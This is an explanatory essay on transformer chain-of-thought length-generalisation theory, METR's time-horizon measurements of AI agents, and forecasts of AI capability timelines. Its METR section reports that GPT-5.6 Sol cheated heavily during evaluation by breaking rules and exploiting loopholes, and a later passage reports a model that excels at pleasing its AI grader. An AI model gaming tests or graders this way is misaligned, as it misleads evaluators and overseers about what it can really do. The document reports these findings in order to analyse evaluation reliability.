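A conjecture based on experiments can't guarantee what a learner will do. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) tried to prove a firmer result about models that write out their working.

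The proofs assume an idealised learner. For each length n, it is given every correct chain of thought of at most n tokens, including the question, and selects a transformer that predicts every next token in those chains, with a preference for simpler transformers. It can choose only transformers of finite precision in which the effect of position depends only on the distance between tokens and vanishes beyond some distance. No training run works quite like this, but these assumptions make it possible to prove when the learner will converge on a procedure that extends to longer texts.

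A task is length-generalisably learnable if some correct format for the working lets the chosen transformer generalise to longer chains. Once n is large enough, the transformer must also predict every token correctly in these chains, up to a stated length such as 2n.

Earlier researchers had proved that the idealised learner succeeds whenever a program in C-RASP, a relative of RASP-L built around counting, can produce the chain. Kraus and colleagues show that if a yes-or-no problem has such a chain and the model writes with a fixed set of symbols, the problem is in TC0. So the extra power that written steps gave in the earlier proofs is lost once we require guaranteed length generalisation. If the belief about TC0 is right, the guarantee doesn't cover tracking the cups, even though a transformer exists that can do it.

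The hard part is finding things in a long text. After 40 rearrangements, the model has to find the forty-first in the question, where the same rearrangement may appear many times. It also has to find the latest record of something it has updated repeatedly. A network can be built to do both, but the idealised learner is not guaranteed to learn either for texts of every length.

The right format avoids these difficulties for parity. The obvious chain goes through the digits and writes "even" or "odd" after each one, so the model must keep its place in the input. Kraus and colleagues instead have the model alternate between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101, it writes four words, and the last, "odd", is the answer. The model only has to compare the number of words it has written with the number of 1s.

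### Signposts and records of changes

For problems outside TC0, Kraus and colleagues propose two changes. The first gives every position in the input its own label, or signpost, which the model can repeat whenever it refers to that position. Longer problems need more labels, so the set of symbols is no longer fixed. During training, the labels start from a random point in the list, so even short problems expose the model to labels that would otherwise appear only in longer ones.

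The other change is to record both the old and new values at each change. Suppose a cell of the tape starts at 0 and its records are 0 to 1, 1 to 0, and 0 to 1. The cell has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now contain 1. The model can get the current value by counting, without working out which record came last.

With both changes, the idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length. The learner's written working grows only in proportion to the machine's running time and the length of its input.

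To see whether this helps ordinary training, the researchers trained 25-million-parameter transformers on problems of up to 30 or 50 items and tested them on problems up to twice as long. For parity, the format based on alternating words worked at double the training length, while the ordinary format failed. On rearrangements of five items, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding records of changes improved the results. These results come from the best three runs, chosen using problems longer than those in training, so a typical run may do worse.

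Signposts also helped three existing language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, when the prompt showed them how to use ordinary numbers as labels. None of the three was a reasoning model. MAKER avoided the same difficulty by putting the current position of the disks in every prompt, so the model never had to search for it.

### When steps learned separately combine

Other proofs concern how errors add up when a model repeats a step it has already learned. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, consider a learner that has practised single steps but has never seen a complete chain. They prove that its expected loss on the final answer is at most the sum of its expected losses on the individual steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of tokens in a step but not on the number of steps.

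This means that combining the steps adds no penalty of its own, but the sum still grows with the length of the chain. In the simplest version, the chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step. With an error rate of 0.1%, this gives a limit of 10% for 100 steps, close to the 9.5% that the p^n rule gives. For 1,000 steps the limit is 100%, which is uninformative. Liang and colleagues also constructed a task on which the loss does grow in proportion to the number of steps, so no better bound of this kind can hold in general.

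Another part of the bound comes from limited training data and grows with √(T/n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of examples of each step. Because the model uses the same predictor for every step, training on one step can help with others. Even so, keeping this part constant for a chain ten times as long takes ten times as many examples of each step.

The bound's conditions matter more than its formula. The text in front of the model must contain everything it needs for the next step, and the steps in the long task must resemble those in training. If the steps don't resemble those in training, the bound gets an extra term for each step. A late move in a long Tower of Hanoi solution may follow the same rule as an early one but still look unfamiliar to the model because so much text comes before it.

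### When more steps make the answer worse

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected loss into the loss on the last step when every earlier step was correct and the loss from having followed a wrong path. For example, a model can break 7 × 26 down into 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. Every step is easy, so a model that has never practised such a product can still find it. But if it begins with 7 × 2 = 15, the error of 1 grows to 10 and the final answer is 192.

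Without further assumptions, the second part can be arbitrarily large, even for a model that is very close to the truth on each individual question. If the steps are stable, meaning that small differences in the input can't cause huge differences in the output, the loss stays bounded, grows linearly or grows exponentially, depending on how each step changes the error it inherits. Suppose, for example, that every step adds an error of 1 and multiplies the inherited error by a fixed factor. After 20 steps, the total error is about 2 if the factor is 0.5, 20 if it is 1, and 57 if it is 1.1. A factor below 1 resembles self-correction, since old errors fade. This example suits numerical estimates better than puzzles, where a move is either legal or not.

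*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) finds a similar division in a model that can be solved exactly. A one-layer network is given examples of a linear relationship and repeatedly refines its estimate of the unknown coefficients. Whether the repetitions help depends on how many different tasks the network was trained on. With noise-free data and twice as many examples as unknowns, the paper's formula puts the threshold at 3.5 training tasks per unknown. Above this, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions. Below it, more repetitions eventually make the estimate worse. If there are fewer examples than unknowns, the error levels off above zero even with plenty of training tasks, because the examples don't contain enough information.

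*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) instead treats an answer as a choice among many options, and step-by-step reasoning as a way to split it into smaller choices. In its account, the error of a choice among m options grows with m^(2/d), where d measures how many independent ways the inputs can vary. If d = 4 and there are 4,096 possible answers, one direct choice has an error of 64 units, four choices among eight options have a total error of about 11, and twelve choices between two options have a total of about 17. Past a certain point, extra steps add more error than they remove. These totals are upper limits, and the calculation assumes that the model cannot correct an earlier choice.

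### How much the proofs tell us about real models

A proof that a model must fail at some problem size doesn't establish which size. Merging in pairs combines four rearrangements in two rounds, and a large model has dozens of layers. Yet in He and colleagues' experiments, models that answered without writing out their working did little better than guessing after only four rotations. The TC0 limit is very unlikely to explain a failure that early, and what the models learned in training is a more plausible explanation.

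The barrier theorem is also weaker than it sounds. For a problem outside TC0, it guarantees only that there is some rate of growth in test length, relative to training length, at which the learner fails repeatedly. It doesn't establish failure at twice the training length or any other particular multiple. Because a single wrong token counts as failure, a model that completes 999 out of 1,000 long chains would still fail by this standard, though many people would find it useful.

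Ordinary training may miss a procedure that the idealised learner would find, but reward training lets a model develop its own format for the working, whereas the idealised learner has to imitate the one it is given. A real model also doesn't need infinitely many signposts. Kraus and colleagues point out that a context window of N tokens needs only N/2, though they leave open how a model could learn to use them reliably through ordinary training.

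The proofs are more useful as a source of explanations to test. For example, researchers could ask a current reasoning model to label every item in a long problem and write down the old and new values whenever an item changes, then compare its complexity threshold with and without this format. If the threshold rose a lot, the model probably already had a workable procedure but was losing its place in the text.

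## What measured task lengths say about a threshold

If models had a fixed complexity threshold in practical work, the length of the tasks they can complete would stop growing once they reached it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured that length for models released since 2019, and it has kept growing up to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The way success rates fall as tasks get longer is also some evidence about why models fail, though weaker evidence than it first appears.

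### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Recognising which of four files is a shell script, for example, takes a person three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a program that tests trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

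People with relevant experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then made about eight attempts at each task, in a harness that let it run code, so these are tool-aided results. A program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

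where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. With β = 1 and a horizon of 60 minutes, a model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for an hour.

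### From minutes to hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to METR's page in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

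The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks and new testing software. These changes alone raised GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Opus 4.5's rose much less, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, after it had published those four values. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) explains that the software had been penalising steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length for a strong model, so the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 20%. It had less effect on earlier models. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

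The estimated growth rate of the horizon depends on the starting date. Kwa and colleagues originally found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. METR estimated the doubling time on the larger set of tasks at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR's results up to April 2026, as charted by Poleg, give 188 days since 2019 and 129 days since 2023, so the correction and the newer models barely changed these two trends. The 89-day estimate is the fastest, but it covers the shortest period. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their trend for 2024 and 2025 because it included only seven leading models.

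METR's researchers trust the overall trend more than any one model's horizon. If they happened to choose easy tasks, every model's measured horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would be about right.

None of these series shows growth levelling off, which is good evidence against a fixed limit on tool-aided software tasks at any length METR can measure reliably. But METR's scale ends at about 16 hours, and by early September 2026 METR had added no model since Mythos Preview.

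### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord suggested that agents succeed less often on longer tasks because they have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. An agent's success rate would then halve at regular intervals of task length, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

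This is the p^n rule with minutes of human work instead of steps. The next table shows how reliable an agent must be in each minute to reach a given horizon.

| 50% horizon | Success needed per minute | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98.85% | |
| 2 hours | 99.42% | 0.57 points |
| 4 hours | 99.71% | 0.29 points |
| 8 hours | 99.86% | 0.14 points |
| 16 hours | 99.93% | 0.07 points |

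Each doubling of a model's time horizon needs about half as large a gain in accuracy as the one before. A model can therefore double its horizon while its score on short tasks barely changes. Later doublings are no easier, though, because each one still requires the model to halve its failure rate. On Ord's account, the rise in horizon from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview means that the failure rate per minute fell from about 18% to less than 0.1%.

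Models can lower their failure rate by recovering from more of their mistakes as well as by making fewer. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that in 12 of GPT-4's 31, the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with two of o1's 32. GPT-4's repetition looks like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured. Some of the growth in horizons probably came from better recovery, but Ord's model does not separate this from making fewer mistakes.

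### Comparing the 80% horizon with the 50% horizon

The ratio of a model's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon shows how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model completed everything up to a certain length and nothing beyond it, the two horizons would be almost equal and the ratio would be close to 1. A constant failure rate gives

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

so the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon.

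| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original tasks | 15 minutes | 59 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 27 minutes | 289 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, larger set | About 3 hours | At least 16 hours | At most 0.19 |

Other models give similar results. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, which would make the 80% horizon about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon.

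These ratios are all far from 1, so the models don't share one sharp limit on task length measured in human time. Most are also below 0.32, which means that for those models, success falls off more gradually than a constant failure rate predicts, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones.

Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change as a task goes on:

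success probability = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the length scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls with time. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he withdrew his claim that agents probably have a true half-life. He put the typical value of k at about 0.6, which gives a ratio of 0.15.

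METR's data record whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong, so the "falling failure rate" comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. Agents may become more reliable as they work, and Hamilton suggests that they may be overcoming problems along the way, but the fall could also come from differences between the tasks.

People's success rates fall even more gradually than the models' as tasks get longer. Hamilton's value of k for people is about 0.37, which gives a ratio of about 0.05. So a low ratio is not evidence that a solver lacks general abilities. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also noted that the human data combine people of different ability. Kwa and colleagues add that their payment scheme encouraged people to give up early on some tasks.

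### Why tasks of the same length matter so much

Ord's first paper had warned about a similar mixture of tasks. Even if an agent's failure rate is constant throughout each task, it may be higher for some tasks than for others. The hard tasks lower success at short lengths, while the easy ones keep it from falling quickly at long lengths. Averaged together, they produce a falling failure rate.

Tasks that take people the same time appear to differ greatly in how hard they are for models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for models as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

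We can use this figure to calculate the ratio under two opposite accounts of failure. If a model has a constant failure rate but tasks vary in difficulty by this much (following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the ratio falls from 0.32 to about 0.18. If the model instead completes every task below a certain difficulty and fails every task above it, the ratio is about 0.27, not 1, because human time is only a rough guide to that difficulty. The ratio test can rule out a sharp threshold in human time, but it can't easily distinguish a sharp threshold in difficulty for the model from a steady error rate.

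Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. METR reports that on tasks taking a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If Ord's model applied equally to all of these tasks, GPT-5 would have had a 63% chance of success on even the shortest, and eight successes in eight attempts would happen only about 3% of the time. The variation in results therefore comes mostly from differences between tasks rather than luck on a particular attempt.

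A half-life curve can arise even without random slips. *A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing time horizons*, another LessWrong post, points out that a longer task is more likely to contain a subtask the agent can't do. Suppose each additional hour of task length brings a 10% chance of such a subtask. The share of tasks the agent can complete halves with about every six and a half hours of added length, even though the agent would get the same result each time it repeated a given task.

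### Thresholds hidden in the average

METR's smooth curves could also come from sharp thresholds that differ between kinds of task. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds, and in each the model always succeeds up to a certain length and always fails beyond it. The limits are 7.5, 15 and 30 minutes, then 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. The model succeeds in eight of the ten kinds at 30 minutes and in five at four hours, so its average success rate falls gradually even though each limit is sharp. Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes and its 50% horizon is four hours, a ratio of 0.125.

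If a new model doubles the seven longest limits but makes no progress on the other three, its 50% horizon doubles to eight hours and its 80% horizon stays at 30 minutes. The 50% horizon can therefore rise steadily while models make no progress on some kinds of work.

Some of METR's results show this kind of unevenness. Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded at a public task that involved training a small chatbot by reinforcement learning, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On a task that asked for the formula behind some data, the success rate rose from 0% to 83%. On another public task, both models failed every time. An apparent threshold can therefore disappear on some tasks with the next model and remain on others.

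Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks has stayed near 15 minutes. If he is right, progress on METR's tasks may not carry over to the daily work of an AI laboratory. But the models could still be improving at that work. If slightly more than a fifth of the tasks require something they can't do, such as finding out what a colleague intended, the 80% horizon will stay short however much they improve on the others. A 50% horizon for the same tasks, or success rates for each kind of task, would help to distinguish this from a general stall.

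### How far to trust the ratios

The 80% horizon depends heavily on how METR fits the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. METR tested the effect by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only added successes, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2.

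Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If one curve did both, Opus 4.5's ratio of 80% horizon to 50% horizon would rise from 0.09 to 0.29, close to the value for a constant failure rate. Errors in the human times also tend to lower the ratio. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

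There is some disagreement about what an 80% horizon should mean. It could be the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty, or on a task picked at random. In the discussion of the LessWrong reanalysis, a METR researcher compared the results for what he thought was Opus 4.5. The reanalysis gave 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. The second definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, because they can't count on getting a task of average difficulty.

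Time horizons at higher success rates are even harder to estimate. Hamilton found that his curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, each doing better for seven models. But Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. Errors too rare to measure easily could still make a model unsuitable for work that needs near-perfect reliability.

### The top of the scale and the limits of human time

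METR has few of the long tasks that matter most for measuring the newest models. Its larger set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more and none takes more than 30. People had successfully completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions. A few tasks can therefore change a leading model's horizon considerably. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those problems.

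Cheating can affect the measured horizon even more. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole, which gave Sol a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that counting them as successes would raise the horizon to more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts would have removed some of the most informative tasks.

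Neither figure is a good measure of what Sol could do without cheating. When a model exploits a loophole, we can't tell whether it could have done the task. The lower figure is probably too low if Sol cheated on tasks it could have solved, and the higher one counts cheating as success. The evidence that horizons were still growing in mid-2026 is therefore weaker than the evidence from the longer series up to that spring.

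The tasks also leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. Most involve software, a program can mark all of them, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or limited resources. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for task length. No task had more than eight kinds, but they thought writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Success rates on the messier tasks had risen about as fast as on the others. This is some reassurance that the trend also applies to ordinary work, but the tasks models can complete there may still be shorter than the measurements suggest.

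The human times also depend on who does the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the sample of people as small and biased. Kwa and colleagues found that, on problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81, so the same task could count as short or fairly long.

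Even accurate human completion times don't measure complexity in any of the four senses described earlier. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at once. The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes over a million moves, but a programmer needs only a few minutes to solve it with code. So we can't tell from a 16-hour horizon how many disks a model could handle unaided.

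## Capability forecasts and what they assume about generalisation

Many forecasts of AI capability extend METR's trend beyond the longest tasks that METR can measure. Forecasters disagree mostly about how long the trend will last and which kinds of work it covers, and both depend on what models have learned.

### From 12 hours to a working month

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times to reach it.

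Horizons double every 89 days on METR's trend since 2024, and every 207 days on Kwa and colleagues' original trend. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo adopted an estimate between the two, four months, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In a January note published by METR (2026), one of its researchers wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which means they doubled about every three and a half months.

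| Doubling time | Time needed | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 207 days | 26 months | April 2028 |

These dates are for a 50% chance of success. At 80%, Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, has a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 5.8 doublings, and the three dates become September 2027, March 2028 and July 2029.

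METR couldn't confirm any of these dates with its current tasks, which are too short. Part of the trend also depends on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the original set that take between one and four hours, the range in which leading models advanced during 2025.

### Three assumptions about the limit

The table below keeps the four-month doubling time and changes only the assumption about what models can learn.

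| Assumption | One-month horizon | Work that AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Models have a limit that tools can't bypass | Later than May 2027, or never | Shorter tasks, with people dividing up projects and checking the results |
| Models have a limit, but tools and decomposition bypass it | May 2027 | Long projects that software can split into steps and check |
| Ability grows only where there are training data or checkable rewards | May 2027 in software, perhaps the 2030s elsewhere | Programming and mathematics long before work that depends on judgement |

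The effect of a limit that tools can't bypass depends on what share of failures it causes. In Ord's half-life model, a one-month (167-hour) horizon requires a failure rate per minute one-fourteenth of Opus 4.6's. If more than about 7% of Opus 4.6's failures come from a cause that nothing can remove, the horizon never reaches a month. If the share is 25%, the horizon stops growing at 48 hours. If it is 5%, a month is still possible, but the rate of other failures has to halve 5.4 times instead of 3.8, which delays the one-month horizon from May to December 2027.

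Forecasters would have trouble seeing such a limit in advance. With a permanent share of 5%, Opus 4.6's horizon would be growing only 5% more slowly than with no limit. Ephektikoi (2026), in *Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Will Prove in the End to be a Dead End*, an essay written with AI help, similarly argues that a falling error rate is compatible with a floor above zero. That is correct, but the forecast depends on where the floor is, which the argument doesn't establish.

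If tools and decomposition do bypass the limit, the limit has little effect on the date, because METR's horizons already come from models that can run code. MAKER showed how far decomposition can go when people supply the strategy and the steps. Commercial products use a looser version of the same approach. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), a November column, describes the source code that Anthropic published by mistake in March for its programming assistant, Claude Code. The code had more than 500,000 lines, and researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. The line count doesn't measure how much of the assistant's ability comes from that infrastructure. But the columnist, who builds such systems for companies, recalls that until 2025 a model left in a loop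 for ten steps would lose track of its task.

Harness improvements might also run out. A better harness that quadrupled the horizon would provide eight months of growth at the four-month doubling rate, but only once. If much of the recent growth came from harnesses, the trend could slow even while the models kept improving at the same pace.

Under the third assumption, models reach a one-month horizon at different times in different kinds of work. If models have a one-hour horizon in a field where no program can check the answers, and that horizon doubles every year, it would reach a month in mid-2033, six years after software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains why such a gap might arise. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own training material by proposing solutions and checking them. In strategic planning or creative writing, nobody can check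 most answers automatically, so errors may build up when models train on their own output. Developers could train other models to act as judges, but the report calls that approach largely theoretical.

A model can also learn to satisfy its grader. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (late November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He found it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is a reviewer's impression, not a controlled test, but it is what we would expect if training improves what the reward measures more than other abilities.

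### What the published forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its April update, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone brings the date forward by about six months, although it rests on judgement, not measurement, of what long projects require.

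In August, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. It therefore added two methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers, and in its simplest form assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives a date of about May 2028.

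The result is sensitive to the starting uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low. With a starting value of 1.04 and everything else unchanged, the calculation gives spring 2030.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method. They say they tried not to look at the results first but may still have favoured their existing views.

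The full uplift model also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, because the forecasters consider it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some important ones. Anyone who believes in a limit that tools can't bypass would reject this assumption, and we can't determine who is right from current uplift. Lifland does allow for a milder version of the problem by adding some time in case of data shortages. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, lowers the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to account for unknown factors that might delay it. All of these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a delay caused by regulation wouldn't count against them. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by 24 November.

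The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey in April and May. The survey's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is demanding, requiring a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

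The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, say 2047. Because these years apply only if the panel agrees before 2100, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

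Since the definition covers every occupation, the date depends on the slowest one. A forecaster who expects ability to grow mainly where answers can be checked could therefore accept 2028 for automated coding and 2050 for AGI. But the panel also expected slow progress in software. The median expert thought models would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The best horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and even at a doubling time of 207 days it would reach eight hours in September 2027.

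Metaculus, a website that collects public forecasts, has separate questions for an easier and a harder milestone. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, gives medians from early 2026 of February 2028 for "weakly general AI" and July 2033 for "general AI". By late July, Metaculus's question list showed August 2028 and October 2032. These medians combine forecasts from people with different assumptions, so they can't be traced to any one view of generalisation.

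The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD, instead of a single date.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Current methods reach fundamental limits, or investment or computing power runs short |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can correct errors on longer tasks | Reasoning models generalise less well than developers hoped |
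| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Developers overcome current limits by extending existing methods or finding new ones |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks | Major breakthroughs, with AI contributing more and more to its own development |

The report considers all four scenarios plausible and says experts disagree about which is most likely. The worked extrapolation reaches a one-month horizon by 2028, two years before the date of the "continues" scenario, but only for software tasks at a 50% success rate. That scenario covers many professions and requires models to deal with people and learn on the job.

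### A limit of language models, or slower progress for other reasons

Critics of short timelines don't all make the same claim, though they often appear together in news coverage. Yann LeCun, Subbarao Kambhampati and Gary Marcus argue that language models lack something they need. Toby Ord and Andrej Karpathy expect slower progress but don't claim that the models can never reach the predicted capabilities.

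LeCun calls models built only on word prediction a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. Ephektikoi summarises his alternative as a system that learns a model of how the world works. LeCun's case for world models doesn't depend on his argument about accumulating errors. If Kambhampati is right that language models mainly recall and recombine what they have seen, progress should be slowest on problems unlike any in the training data, even when each problem is short.

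In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), Marcus argued that "pure scaling", making language models larger and giving them more data, had failed to produce AGI. This is a narrower criticism than many of his readers suppose. He has long favoured combining neural networks with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. In a November 2026 interview reported by Infobae, he said that companies have been doing this since late 2023 but don't like to admit it. He can therefore accept that tools get around a limit of language models and treat this as support for his view. A forecaster can also agree with him about pure scaling and still expect rapid automation.

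Marcus raises separate objections to METR's trend in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He points out that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether a model can work reliably, and that nobody has measured the trend at 95% or 99%. He expects current techniques to work best in programming and mathematics, where software can verify the answers. He also compares the extrapolation to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling until it leaves for college. This comparison is a good reason not to extend the trend indefinitely, but it doesn't show whether growth will stop before or after another 3.8 doublings.

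Ord expects AI progress to slow for economic reasons. In a 2026 discussion of his series on AI and computing power, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that recent gains have relied heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason for longer, and that each further gain from either requires a steeply rising amount of computing. This would slow progress even if models learned general algorithms, and cheaper computing would lessen the slowdown.

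Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. When Patel asked what the bottlenecks were, he answered, "Actually making it work" (FutureSearch, 2025). Drawing on his experience with self-driving cars, he described a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. If the nines come at a steady rate, the horizon grows exponentially, as in METR's trend, because each extra nine makes it about ten times as long. At a doubling time of four months, a nine takes 13 months. Karpathy's experience at Tesla suggests that a nine can take much longer in work where mistakes are dangerous.

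### How earlier predictions have done

Several cautious forecasts have already proved too slow. In a tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute's 2026 panel gave median forecasts of 3.4 and 3.5 hours for the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

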